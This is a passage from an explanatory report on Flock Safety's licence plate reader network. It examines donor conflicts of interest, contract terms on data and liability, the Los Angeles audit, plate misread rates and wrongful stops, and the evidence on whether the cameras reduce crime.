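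The indirect benefit could be much larger. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies police surveillance, told The Nevada Independent that the donors have a financial interest in proving that Flock works in Las Vegas, so that it can sell elsewhere. Horowitz's stated reasons may be true, but a donor who sincerely wants safer streets still has a conflict of interest if they own part of the company that benefits.

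### Chris Larsen and San Francisco

San Francisco did vote on its largest gift, a 2025 offer of nearly $9.4 million for the police's real-time centre from the cryptocurrency company Ripple and the San Francisco Police Community Foundation. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of Ripple, set up the foundation in 2023 but does not sit on its board. Ripple supplied office space that it no longer used, worth about $2.1 million. The foundation's share, about $7.25 million, included roughly $5.3 million for 12 drones, their docking stations and software.

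San Francisco's police commission unanimously accepted the gift, which one commissioner called "by far the largest one-time donation" he thought the commission had considered, according to Mission Local (2025), a local news site. City law also requires the Board of Supervisors to approve any gift to the police worth more than $10,000. The board approved this one by 9 votes to 2 on 29 July 2025, according to its *Accept and Expend In-Kind Gift* (2025). The approval was retroactive to 30 April, and the police had already had the sublease since May.

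The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' ordinance *Administrative Code* (2025) also waived competitive bidding for purchases with the foundation's money. One of the city's reasons was that the sublease, which was part of the gift, was short and police needed to use the equipment soon.

Larsen had also given $250,000 to the campaign for Proposition E, which voters approved in March 2024, according to Mission Local (2025). The measure exempted police drones from the city's surveillance ordinance. Although the citywide vote was public, it approved only a general policy, and voters did not choose the supplier, the number of drones or who would pay for them.

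Larsen's critics mostly object to his political power, and EFF does not accuse him of owning part of the drone suppliers. In Mission Local's report, EFF's Matthew Guariglia said that a city taking a rich person's money gives up "even the power of the pocketbook". A council can normally cut funding for a product if it dislikes how police use it, but that threat is weak if a donor will replace the money.

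Police and their supporters on the Board reply that the centre had helped in more than 500 arrests by mid-2025, and that officers can avoid dangerous chases by following suspects with drones. The city did not publish an estimate of how many of those arrests would have happened without the centre.

In July 2026 the commission approved another $3 million from the foundation. 48 Hills' *Billionaire Chris Larsen gifts more millions to SF's growing surveillance state* (2026) attributed the gift to Larsen, but Mission Local (2026) traced the money to the software company Salesforce. Giving through a foundation can make it hard to see who is paying. The police had specific plans for only $915,000, which would buy two drone docking stations and equipment to counter other people's drones. They left the other $2.085 million for technology and running costs in later years, according to the San Francisco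 Police Department's *Accept and Expend Gift* (2026). Supervisors asked to approve the gift could not know what most of the money would buy.

### Officers who help vendors sell

Vendors also benefit from supporters inside police forces. David Cameron, the officer who ran the drone programme in Campbell, California, appeared in a Skydio advertisement and promoted the company in industry webinars and within his own department. He exchanged hundreds of emails with Skydio officials over several years, according to Vice, and spoke to a financial research firm about the company. Buyers in other departments may trust a serving officer more than a salesperson, and can't easily tell how close that officer is to the vendor.

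An officer who hopes to work for a vendor after leaving the force has a similar conflict of interest. Cities could require a waiting period before an officer takes such a job, and bar officers from advertising products they help choose. Neither rule would stop an officer from giving another force an honest opinion.

### Do gifts save public money?

The best argument for gifts and trials is that police can test a product before taxpayers pay for it. A council that buys cameras after six months of local use should know more than one that has only seen a sales presentation. Ed Obayashi, a California prosecutor and expert on police practices, told Hill that a donated vehicle saves taxpayers the cost of replacing equipment. The gifts to the Las Vegas emergency call centre may also have helped. Horowitz reported that staff answered 95 percent of calls within 15 seconds in the first nine months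 of 2024, up from 66 percent a year earlier.

That argument works only if somebody runs the trial as a test. The police would need to decide beforehand what result would make them return the equipment, and compare the streets that have it with similar streets that don't. An independent evaluator would have to publish the result. Otherwise, a trial mainly gets officers used to the product.

The savings may also be temporary. In an interview with The Nevada Independent, a former Las Vegas officer asked who would pay once the force relied on the cameras and the Horowitz money stopped. San Francisco now faces a small version of that problem. Ripple paid for the centre's office only until the end of December 2026, while the foundation's latest gift would pay for technology there for three years.

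A public list of gifts is a first step toward addressing the conflict of interest. The San Francisco Police Department publishes one, which includes the foundation's millions. Such a list would be more useful if it also showed the original donor and any stake that donor has in the supplier. The simplest remedy is to separate the gift from the choice of product. Horowitz could give the police money for plate readers, the city could invite bids from Flock and its competitors, and the council could vote on the winner and on the cost after the gift runs out.

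## What the contracts give the company, and what stays secret

When a city council approves a supplier, it also accepts the supplier's terms, even if its members haven't read them. In March 2026, Berkeley's Police Accountability Board, which advises the city council on policing, received Flock's agreement less than 27 hours before its meeting to review the document. In its *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), the board complained that police reports to the council had left out several of the most important clauses.

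### Flock's standard terms

Flock Safety's *Terms and Conditions* (2025) apply unless a customer negotiates different terms. Under clause 4.1, the customer keeps all rights in its data, including the images, and Flock may not sell that data. Flock may use it to run the service.

Clause 4.3 also lets Flock strip the identifying details from the same data and use what remains, anywhere in the world, forever, to improve its products, develop new ones and train machine learning software. Flock may distribute this "Anonymized Data" but not sell it.

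The order form sets the retention period, which has usually been 30 days. During that time, clause 5.3 lets Flock give images to police, officials or other third parties if the law requires it, or if Flock believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to deal with fraud, an emergency, or a security or technical problem. The clause doesn't require Flock to ask the customer first.

Clause 2.4 lets Flock change its platform whenever it thinks a change is necessary or useful, including to strengthen its competitive position. Berkeley's board blames this clause for an incident in Mountain View, California, where police found that Flock had opened their scans to outside searches without telling the department.

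The agreement renews automatically unless one side objects at least 30 days before it ends, so a city that misses the deadline is committed for at least another year. A city can leave early if Flock becomes insolvent, or commits a material breach and fails to fix it within 30 days. Clause 11.15 also lets public bodies leave with 30 days' notice if no money is appropriated for the contract. A council can therefore end the contract through its budget, but a police chief can't end it just because he or she has lost confidence in Flock.

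Flock provides the service "as is" and accepts no liability to the customer for inaccurate data. Its total liability can't exceed the customer's fees for the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It also promises to cover the customer's costs when somebody else makes a claim (an indemnity), but only for intellectual property disputes and injuries that its installation work causes, and the same 12-month limit applies.

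Suppose a city rents 20 Flock cameras for $50,000 a year. If an installer drops a pole on a pedestrian and the pedestrian wins $300,000 from the city, Flock's indemnity covers $50,000. If a camera misreads a plate and the city pays a wrongly arrested driver $35,000, the indemnity covers nothing. The driver, who never signed the agreement, can still try to sue Flock directly.

### How a city can own data that Flock keeps using

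Flock says that customers own the data. Two lawyers told Gioino that this can be true even if Flock retains the data and trains its technology on it. A customer can own data and still give Flock permission to use it. Similarly, a photographer who grants a magazine a perpetual licence to a picture still owns it, but can't stop the magazine from printing it.

A company's rights also depend on how the contract defines the customer's data. In a contract with Everett, Washington, Flock Safety's drone terms exclude from the customer's data anything "to the extent processed by" Flock's services, along with anything those services produce, and make it Flock's property. Read broadly, the exclusion could cover much of what a drone records.

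The standard terms define anonymised data as data that nobody can trace back to a person, directly or indirectly. Berkeley's board argues that plate scans with times and places are easy to trace back. If the board is right, those scans don't meet the definition and Flock has no right to reuse them. But a city would struggle to find out whether Flock was reusing them, because the standard terms give customers no right to inspect what it keeps. In Texas, the Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader* warned that unclear wording might let Flock keep parts of the scan data past the city's seven-day limit and share them with outside police.

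In clause 4.3, Flock says it needs the licence for "continuity of services". Engineers can't easily remove one city's images from software already trained on them, which is a good reason to let Flock keep the trained software after a city leaves, but a weaker one for letting it keep the images. It's also unclear whether the licence lasts for ever, since the list of clauses that survive the end of the agreement omits clause 4.

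Flock's cameras photograph passing cars and read their plates. Garrett Langley, the company's chief executive, told the television station ABC7 that the technology is "pretty simple". The disputed contract clauses concern what happens to the photographs afterwards.

### The Los Angeles audit

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), dated 10 July, covered the police force's three plate reader suppliers, Motorola, Axon and Flock. The force could use scans from 298 cameras on poles, 138 of them from Flock, and about 1,500 in police cars. The force didn't have a formal contract for every service.

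The city's dealings with Flock rested on two memoranda. The inspector general reported that the first, from June 2023, let Flock use recordings and data for any purpose. Gioino quotes the sentence, under which Flock may "use the foregoing for any purpose in Flock's sole discretion". Flock's 2025 standard terms contain a nearly identical sentence, but there "the foregoing" means Flock's software and other intellectual property, and the definition expressly excludes footage. The inspector general misread the 2023 memorandum if it used the same definition, but if it used a broader one, Flock could do almost anything with the city's images.

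The second memorandum is clearer. In it, Flock Safety agreed in January 2025 to lend the police 50 cameras free for six months to deter looting after the Palisades fire. The police were the "sole and exclusive owner" of the data, but Flock received the same perpetual licence to anonymised data, including for training algorithms. Flock also had to keep all the data from the cameras for five years, about 60 times as long as it usually does. The police probably wanted this, because they also store Motorola and Axon scans for five years, although officers can normally search those for only two.

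The inspector general criticised the second memorandum for lacking terms on data breaches or other liability that Flock caused. The criticism is fair for breaches, but Flock did promise to defend the city and cover its costs if someone sued over Flock's conduct or its faulty equipment or software. That promise did not have the limit in Flock's standard terms, so on this point the free loan gave Los Angeles more protection than most paying customers get. However, the copy the inspector general received lacked the city attorney's signature, and the cameras were still in use a year after the loan's six months ended.

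The most serious gap involved Axon, whose cameras sit in about 1,500 police cars. Axon's evidence system can't search scans by plate number, so officers search them through Flock's application. The police had no written agreement with either company on how to protect that data, so the inspector general couldn't say how much of it Flock could see. California's state auditor had told the force in 2020 to put data safeguards into its supplier contracts.

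The Record's coverage of the audit, *LAPD sidelines relationship with license-plate reader company Flock Safety*, repeated a mistaken claim that Flock had wrongly identified 161 cars as stolen. The alerts came from Axon's in-car cameras, so better contract terms with Flock would not have prevented them. The cameras had read the plates correctly, but the cars were not stolen. The inspector general suggested, as one possible cause, that police had been slow to remove recovered cars from the hot list.

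The inspector general recommended that the force stop adding cameras and signing new contracts until the public had been heard. The force's civilian commission should then have to approve a formal contract with every supplier, even one that charges nothing, under the same recommendations. On 11 July, the force let its agreement with Flock lapse and suspended its use of the 138 cameras, according to Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight*. Flock called this a pause, and days later Rogelberg (2026) reported that the two sides were renegotiating. Gioino reported that the force has since drafted a clause that would forbid suppliers from using the city's data to develop AI or other algorithms.

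The Las Vegas police's 2023 contract also gives Flock broad rights to use the data, as The Nevada Independent found.

### What a city can negotiate

Los Angeles had already obtained the kind of terms it now wants from Flock. The Los Angeles Police Department's *Professional Services Agreement* (2024) with Peregrine, worth up to $2.79 million, makes the city the owner of its data and of anything Peregrine derives from it. Peregrine may use the data only to serve the city, which can withdraw that permission at any time. Who writes the first draft seems to matter a good deal, since the city built this contract around its own standard provisions, while the anonymised data clause in Flock's 2025 memorandum closely follows Flock's own.

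A version of Flock Safety's *Master Services Agreement* prepared for Dunwoody, Georgia, is much stricter than the standard terms.

| Term | Flock's standard terms | Flock's terms for Dunwoody | Peregrine in Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training software on the city's data | Flock may use anonymised data | Flock needs the city manager's written consent | Peregrine may use the data only to serve the city |
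| End of the contract | Flock's licence to anonymised data is perpetual | Flock deletes the data and certifies this in writing | Peregrine returns a copy and its licence ends |
| Data breach | No deadline for telling the city | Flock tells the city within 72 hours | Peregrine tells the city within 24 hours |
| City's right to audit the vendor | None | Yes, with reasonable notice | Once a year |

Under the Dunwoody text, if the city orders a new Flock product, the order itself counts as consent to training in connection with that product. A city that keeps buying would gradually lose the protection it negotiated.

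Changing suppliers wouldn't necessarily help either. Motorola's contract with Santa Ana, California, lets it use customer data, including personal information, to improve its products and create new ones. That clause doesn't require Motorola to anonymise the data first.

### Lock-in and the argument about monopolies

A police force can negotiate better terms more easily before it depends on a supplier. *The Harms of Police Surveillance Technology Monopolies* (Joh and Joo, 2022) explains how that dependence grows, using Axon as an example.

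In 2017, Axon offered every American police department a free year of body cameras. The cameras worked only with Axon's software, so a department that wanted to keep them had to subscribe. An executive at a rival company called the offer a "Venus flytrap". Axon also gave one department $71,000 worth of recording equipment for interview rooms, on condition that it renewed its body camera contract for five years.

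By 2020, Axon's most expensive package cost $239 per officer per month for at least five years. For a force of 100 officers, that comes to:

$239 × 100 officers × 60 months = $1,434,000

A police force can switch suppliers when its contract ends, but it has to go through a new purchasing process, replace the cameras and retrain its officers. Courts may still need the old recordings, so the force also has to convert years of video to a new format or pay two suppliers at once. Axon's revenue from subscription packages rose from about $91 million in 2016 to about $377 million in 2019.

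Joh and Joo accept that a single system has advantages. About half of local police departments have fewer than ten full-time officers and can't manage this technology themselves, and combined records could help reveal patterns of misconduct. But they worry that one dominant company, without a public agency's duty to be transparent, would decide how police cameras and software work, which shapes how officers investigate people. They doubt that competition law would stop this, because American courts mostly ask whether customers pay higher prices or get worse products, and the customer here is the police force. A monopoly could keep prices low and police chiefs satisfied while residents lost any say over how their city watched them.

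Their argument fits body cameras better than plate readers. Police may need body camera video for years, but most plate scans expire within weeks, and Flock owns the cameras and has to remove them. The San Francisco Standard counted 82 Flock contracts that customers terminated between August 2021 and May 2026, according to Gioino, so customers can leave. A force that leaves loses access to other agencies' scans, and that loss grows with Flock's network.

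Leaving also gets harder when one company supplies everything, which worried Berkeley's board. The city already had Flock's plate readers, and its police proposed adding drones, 16 fixed cameras and video from private owners, all through Flock. The board acknowledged that a single system would be convenient, but a fault or policy change at Flock could then disrupt all of it at once. It wrote that the city's bargaining power "is highest before signing."

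The board also found that Flock could end the agreement if a scandal in Berkeley might damage Flock's reputation, while Berkeley had no matching right. It estimated that liability would be limited to $65,000 to $80,000 per programme, even if a mistake by Flock opened residents' data to federal agencies. The board asked the council to delay its vote and seek nine changes, including a right to end the contract without proving a breach, a veto over transferring the contract to a company that buys Flock, and financial penalties for unauthorised access to data.

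### Trade secrets

A city can read its contract, but the software behind an alert is harder to examine because companies often treat it as a trade secret. Under Flock's standard terms, a customer ordered to disclose Flock's confidential information must warn Flock first so that the company can contest the order. Joh and Joo report that police departments have also cited trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements when defence lawyers and journalists asked how their tools worked.

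The companies say they need secrecy mainly because rivals could copy products they paid to develop. Police add that criminals could learn to evade the technology. To protect active investigations, the Dunwoody text would require Flock to hide case numbers and investigators' notes in search records when the city answers records requests.

The law professor Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that companies should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets from criminal defendants. A judge can already issue a protective order, which lets the defence examine the material but forbids passing it on. This protects the company's secrets from rivals without keeping relevant evidence from someone who may go to prison, as a privilege would.

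Courts have ruled both ways on whether companies can keep their software's workings secret from defendants. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence even though the maker of COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, wouldn't reveal how it weighed his answers. Loomis could see only his answers and his score. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered that the defence receive, under a protective order, the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples. Neither product is a surveillance tool, but a defendant could make the same arguments about a plate reader or gunshot sensor.

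Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, examined 168 legal disputes over automated decisions, most of them outside policing. Among those that had ended, people won 1 of 11 when they got no access to the evidence and 101 of 109 when they got at least some. The gap probably overstates the effect of access, because people with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence. Stewart proposes letting people test whether altered inputs change a system's result, without giving them the code. For example, a driver's lawyer could run photographs of similar plates through the license plate reader that led to a stop.

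Sometimes the agreements themselves are missing. In February 2024, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition asked the Los Angeles police for all their agreements with Flock. According to Fox LA's *LAPD sued over Flock Safety license plate cameras*, the coalition says in its lawsuit that the police have produced only one expired document from 2025. The 2023 memorandum was already in force when the coalition asked. The police may have concealed it, or they may keep poor records, since they also failed to give their own inspector general complete records.

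## Licence plate readers: how they work, how often they err and whether they reduce crime

Under Flock's standard terms, if police arrest the wrong driver because of a misread plate, the city itself pays. How much it pays and how many drivers are frightened depend on how often the system goes wrong and at which step.

### From photograph to traffic stop

Plate readers date from the 1970s. By 2022 about 40 percent of American police forces used them in some form, according to an estimate cited by ASIS International, a professional body for security managers. The system works in eight steps:

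1. A camera photographs a passing car. Flock's cameras stand beside the road and run on solar power. The ones in Los Angeles patrol cars scan whenever the car is switched on.
2. Software turns the picture of the plate into text and works out which state issued it.
3. Flock's software also describes the car. It records the make, body type and colour, along with damage, roof racks and non-standard wheels, according to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*.
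4. The system stores the picture, text, description, time and place until the retention period ends.
5. Software compares the plate with one or more hot lists, such as the FBI's national file of stolen vehicles and alerts for missing children.
6. A match sends an alert to the police.
7. An officer decides whether to act on it. Before stopping anyone, the officer should compare the photograph with the real plate and car, and find out whether the entry is still current.
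8. Investigators can search the stored scans later, with or without a plate number.

Officers have little time for the seventh step. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General found that an alert in a patrol car doesn't immediately show why the plate is on the list, so the officer has to look that up on the car's computer. Los Angeles officers often treat the stop as high-risk, which means calling for backup, a supervisor and air support, and ordering the driver out. One wrong character or a record that somebody forgot to delete can lead to such a stop.

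### Searching without a plate number

When a witness doesn't remember the plate, officers can type a description into FreeForm, a Flock tool that searches for people as well as cars. According to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, officers have searched for a "person on skateboard" and a "heavy-set male with a black and white hat", and some searches mentioned race. Flock says its plate readers don't recognise faces or identify people. Even without face matching, a distinctive tattoo or jacket can narrow a search to one person.

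A plate scan on its own records where a car was, but not who was driving. Flock Nova lets police search scans together with police reports, emergency call logs, jail records, public records and material from the open internet. A detective could start with a grey van outside a shop and find its registered owner, the owner's past calls to the police and anyone who shares the address. Police could already make those connections by hand, but Nova makes the work fast enough to do in minor cases as well as murders. Flock dropped the idea of including data from security breaches after 404 Media reported on it.

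### Where the mistakes come from

Some errors happen in the software. The camera in Toledo misread Brandon Upchurch's plate, and in June 2026 police in Scotts Bluff, Nebraska, stopped automotive journalist Tim Esterdahl after a reader misread the plate on a Range Rover he was testing, according to the Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm. A system can also match a plate to the wrong vehicle. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, police matched a family's Colorado plate to a stolen motorcycle registered in Montana. They held the mother and her relatives, including her six-year-old daughter, at gunpoint and made them lie face down on hot pavement. Comparing the family's vehicle with the record would have revealed the error. The city paid a $1.9 million settlement in 2024, CBS News reported.

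Other errors start in the hot list and occur even when the camera reads the plate correctly. On 6 August 2026 a Flock alert linked a car on Interstate 94 in Wisconsin to a Milwaukee homicide and an armed suspect. Officers from the suburb of Brookfield stopped it and ordered Amber Newell and another person out at gunpoint. The Brookfield Police Department (2026) said Milwaukee police then told the officers that the car and its occupants were no longer wanted. The officers let both people go.

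Milwaukee police had already cleared the car, but their staff had left the alert in Flock's system. "This was not a Flock issue," the force wrote, according to CBS 58's *Brookfield police stop vehicle on I-94 after outdated Flock alert*. In TMJ4's *Brookfield police chief defends officers' high-risk traffic stop based on Flock alert*, Brookfield's police chief, Christopher Garcia, said his officers "did not stop the 'wrong' vehicle" because they had stopped the one in the alert. Both statements are accurate. Newell told TMJ4 that she had lost work since the stop, and she has hired a lawyer.

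Stateline's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026) reports that she also said police had stopped her at gunpoint earlier the same week. If the same alert caused both stops, police missed a chance to find and delete the entry after the first. An expiry date would have given some protection. Entries that Los Angeles police type in by hand expire after three days, while entries on California's state list stay until the agency that made them removes them. Milwaukee was responsible for its own list, but a vendor can decide whether old entries keep producing alerts by default.

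Police can also make mistakes when the data is accurate. In November 2025, San Diego police arrested Hugo Parra over an attempted carjacking at gunpoint, and he spent a month in jail. Police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo and a man in a grey hoodie. Parra was wearing a white hoodie and was in a friend's car that roughly matched the description. He argues in his lawsuit that the time on the Flock picture shows the car was five miles from the crime when it happened, according to Ars Technica's *Man jailed for a month despite Flock showing he was 5 miles* (2026).

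The Institute for Justice has collected at least 27 cases in which police stopped innocent drivers at gunpoint or jailed them after plate reader errors, according to *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, an analysis by the public relations firm Red Banyan. The firm attributes only about a third of the cases to machine error, so a better camera would have prevented only a minority of them. The total is a minimum, because such collections depend on press reports and public records.

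### How many alerts are wrong

Flock says that its system produces fewer than nine "human-reported errors" for every million alerts. That figure leaves out errors that nobody reports, such as when an officer sees that the camera has read a 9 as an 8 and drives on without telling anyone. If 300,000 of a million alerts were wrong and officers reported eight of them, Flock could truthfully publish a figure of eight per million. To measure the real error rate, somebody would have to check every alert in a sample against the photograph and the police record, then calculate the share that were wrong.

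Police in Roseville, California, reviewed 1,427 alerts for stolen cars and felonies from 2023 and 2024 and found that the software had misread the plate in 71 percent of them, or about 1,013. If Flock's figure of nine per million were the error rate for alerts, a force with as many alerts as Roseville would expect about one wrong alert every 150 years.

None of Roseville's misreads led to a stop or an arrest, Red Banyan notes. The Roseville Police Department requires officers to have grounds for suspicion beyond an alert before any stop, a rule it says protects residents. The rule evidently works, but it takes up staff time. The camera misread one resident's plate at least six times, and a dispatch supervisor eventually remarked that staff had memorised it. Carscoops (2026) reported that emails show Flock's engineers trying to fix the recurring errors, and that the police have kept the system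 because they say it helps solve crimes.

Flock replies that Roseville is unusual. Roseville's cameras are older, sit higher and farther from the traffic than the company recommends, and photograph only the backs of cars. That may well explain part of the result, and 71 percent is not a reliable estimate for the whole country. But the force told Flock about the problem for years, and in April 2025 a supervisor reported that 16 of the previous week's 17 flagged plates were wrong.

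How can a company that advertises high accuracy have a customer with so many false alerts? Partly because wanted cars are so rare that misreads can outnumber them. The advertised figures also vary with the unit. Flock has claimed anything from 93 to 99 percent, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. Both ends of that range could describe the same camera. If software reads 99 percent of individual characters correctly, and its errors are independent of one another, then the share of seven-character plates it reads entirely correctly is:

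0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93, or 93 percent

At 96 percent accuracy per character, which Red Banyan gives as Flock's published minimum, the same calculation gives a 75 percent chance of reading a whole seven-character plate correctly. A buyer who sees "96 percent" in a brochure should ask whether it refers to characters or whole plates.

An independent laboratory could measure Flock's misread rate by filming known plates at measured speeds and distances. IPVM, which tests security cameras, has published tests of readers from Motorola, Axis, Genetec and others. It says it repeatedly offered to pay full price for Flock's products over two years and that Flock blocked the purchase each time. The best public measurement of Flock's misreads therefore comes from one city's police, who used cameras that Flock considers badly placed.

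Licence plate readers in Los Angeles made about 210 million scans in August and September 2025. Alerts in patrol cars led officers to 337 stolen vehicles, but another 161 alerts were false because the hot list was wrong about a correctly read plate. False alerts therefore made up about a third of the 498 total. The police didn't fully record what officers did after each alert, so the true share could be higher or lower. The same alerts led to 74 arrests and nine pursuits.

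Jalopnik reported that Roseville's cameras also failed to flag some cars that police were looking for. Neither drivers nor officers will report an alert that never came, and Flock's figure of nine per million doesn't count these errors either.

### Whether crime falls

Flock's marketing has relied on before-and-after comparisons from individual towns. Forbes' *Flock Installed AI Cameras In This Small City* (2024) checked several. In San Marino, California, home burglaries fell from 32 in the first five months of 2020 to seven in the same months of 2021, after Flock's cameras arrived, and the company claimed a 70 percent cut in crime. But the town had 60 home burglaries in all of 2019 and 63 in all of 2023. In Dayton, Ohio, Flock advertised a 43 percent fall in one neighbourhood's crime rate between 2018 and 2020, but the cameras went up in March 2020, more than a year into that decline.

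Researchers have tried two better methods. The first is to assign the technology to places at random. Taylor, Koper and Woods (2012), in *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona*, ran such an experiment in Mesa with readers on police vehicles. Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University sent patrol cars with readers to places where car theft was common. The second method is to study the effects of fixed cameras as cities install them. Shjarback and Sarkos (2025), in *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader*, studied Atlantic City, New Jersey, which is on an island and put readers on every road in and out. They compared crime after the expansion with a projection of the earlier trend.

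The largest study by far is a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers who described it in City Journal. They knew the month in which each of 216 police agencies switched on its first fixed camera, and compared crime in their jurisdictions with crime in those of about 1,800 other agencies of similar size.

| Study | What changed | No detectable change |
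|---|---|---|
| Mesa, readers on police vehicles | More stolen cars recovered, more arrests | Car theft |
| George Mason, readers on patrol cars | Nothing | Car theft |
| Atlantic City, fixed readers | Fewer shootings, car thefts and property crimes | Violent crime overall |
| 216 agencies, fixed readers | Car theft down about 11 percent in the first year, cleared thefts up about 16 percent, recoveries about six hours quicker | Share of stolen cars recovered |

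The two older trials have the more trustworthy design, but they tested readers on patrol cars, which scan a street for a few minutes, rather than fixed readers, which scan it all day.

The 2026 estimate is useful because it uses a comparison group. Car theft was falling nationally, so a simple before-and-after count would have overstated the cameras' effect. Other property crime in the camera towns didn't fall as much, which suggests that something specific to cars contributed to the drop in thefts.

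The cameras may not have caused the fall in car theft. Police forces often buy plate readers as part of a wider drive against car theft, as Mourtgos and Adams acknowledge, and in their data cleared cases were already rising in the last months before the cameras went live. Such a drive would reduce car theft without affecting burglary, which is the pattern that otherwise points to the cameras. Thieves may also have moved to towns without readers. If some of those towns are in the comparison group, the study would count thefts that had moved there as thefts prevented.

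Flock supplied the installation records but didn't pay for the research or shape its design, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026). The company also says the fall in car theft was largest where theft had been worst. A result of this size seems plausible, and it is much smaller than Flock's marketing claims. A town with 100 car thefts a year would have 11 fewer. If it rented 20 cameras at about $2,500 each, it would pay roughly $4,500 for each theft prevented, not counting any help with other crimes or any harm to privacy.

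There is less evidence on whether the readers help police solve crimes. American police cleared only 8.2 percent of car thefts by arrest in 2023, and a 16 percent rise would bring that to about 9.5 percent. *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) followed detectives' cases in a large city that had installed nearly 100 fixed readers. It covered car theft, theft of vehicle parts and robbery, which accounted for most of the readers' investigative use, and found tentative signs that police closed more car theft and robbery cases.

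In Atlanta, Flock's home city, the network has grown to more than 28,000 connected cameras, but the share of crimes that police solve hasn't improved, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026). Most of those cameras can't be plate readers, and one city's figures aren't enough to tell what would have happened without them. Still, if the cameras had greatly improved detective work, the share of crimes solved should have risen.

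The National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* describes a project to study several forces at once. It estimates that 66 percent of agencies with more than 100 officers had readers by 2016, when few rigorous studies of the technology existed.

### The claim that Flock helps solve 10 percent of crime

In early 2024 Flock announced that its technology was "instrumental in solving 10 percent of reported crime in the U.S." Andreessen Horowitz restated the figure as "about 2,200 crimes daily" at the top of the page for Langley's talk to its investors.

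Flock Safety based its estimate on a survey of its police customers between April and June 2023. It kept the 123 answers that had enough detail, combined them with FBI crime data, and used regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity varies with others, to look for factors associated with more solved cases. It then extended the result to all its customers, which gave a total of over 700,000 crimes a year, and divided that by the number of crimes reported nationwide.

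Rough arithmetic casts doubt on the total of 700,000. If that is a tenth of reported crime, Americans report about seven million crimes a year. If police solve one in five, which is near the recent national rate for violent and property crime combined, they solve 1.4 million. Flock would then have helped with half of all crimes solved in the United States, even though many places had none of its cameras.

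Two Flock employees wrote the paper, with two academics as consultants, according to IPVM. Forbes showed it to six criminal justice scholars, who all found problems with its conclusions. Jeffrey Fagan of Columbia University doubted that it would survive peer review. Sarah Brayne of the University of Texas at Austin objected to the sample because customers who chose to buy the cameras and answer Flock's survey aren't typical of American police.

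One of the two consultants, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, then distanced himself from the study. "I personally would have done things much differently," he said in 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. He had joined late in the process, and he called the data that police forces collect "too varied and incomplete" for meaningful statistics. He planned to interview officers for his next paper instead, according to Techdirt's *Studies Show Flock's ALPRs Reduce Crime…*. Nhan's complaint matters more than the outside criticism because no regression can recover which cases a camera helped to solve if the police never recorded that information.

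Flock has since published a different number. Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) estimates that its technology assisted in 20 percent of cleared cases in the places that use it. This comes from 307 agencies that estimated their own percentage, which Flock then weighted by their FBI crime figures. Flock also estimates that its customers cover a little over 40 percent of national crime. Together these give:

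20 percent × 40 percent = 8 percent of all solved crimes

Assuming 1.4 million solved crimes, as before, that is about 112,000 a year. This is a sixth of the 2024 claim, although it comes from a larger network. The two totals may not count the same kinds of crime, but different definitions alone seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. Flock now calls its census figures "directional estimates", which is a fairer description.

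In the same census, 42 percent of agencies said that Flock was involved in recovering at least half of their stolen cars. Mourtgos and Adams found, however, that the share of stolen cars recovered didn't rise when agencies installed cameras. Both findings can be true, because owners and patrol officers find most recovered cars anyway, and a camera may have found some of them first. A council deciding whether to pay for cameras needs to know how many extra cars they help recover, which a survey about involvement can't measure.

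### What the Brown University case can show

On 13 December 2025 a gunman killed two people at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, and wounded eight. Police had no name or plate number, but a man who had noticed the killer earlier that day told them about a grey Nissan with Florida plates. Gioino reported that Providence police searched scans from more than 70 Flock cameras and found that the car had passed 14 times since 1 December. The pictures showed the plate number, which led police to a rental company, and within a week they had traced the man to a storage unit in New Hampshire.

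Few cases would support the tool better than this one. The crime was grave, the lead was vague, and the system turned a description into a plate number, which detectives would otherwise have had to find by collecting video from shops and houses. The case shows that the system can do what Flock says it does. One case can't show how often this happens, or whether police would have found him anyway a few days later. Flock publicises successes like this almost daily, and its critics collect wrongful stops. With billions of scans a month, both sides will always have more examples, however good or bad the system is on average.

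A single case can still help answer narrower questions, such as how long police need to keep scans. Providence kept them for 30 days. Under the seven-day limit that Flock now recommends, the scans from the first days of December would have been gone by the time of the shooting, but police could have read the plate from any one later picture. The American Civil Liberties Union wants a 48-hour limit, according to Stateline. Under that rule, the result would have depended on how quickly police searched and whether the car had passed a camera in the previous two days. With either limit, police would still have needed the witness's tip to know which car to look for.

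## Who searches the plate network, and how misuse is caught

Providence police searched about 70 cameras to find the killer's car. A single search can cover more than 80,000 cameras, and the officer who runs it doesn't need a warrant or permission from the towns that rent them.

### How a search reaches other towns' cameras

A police force that rents Flock cameras chooses who else may search its scans. According to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), it can share with nobody, particular agencies, every agency in its state or within a certain distance, or agencies nationwide. An administrator turns on the nationwide option, National Lookup, by ticking one box.

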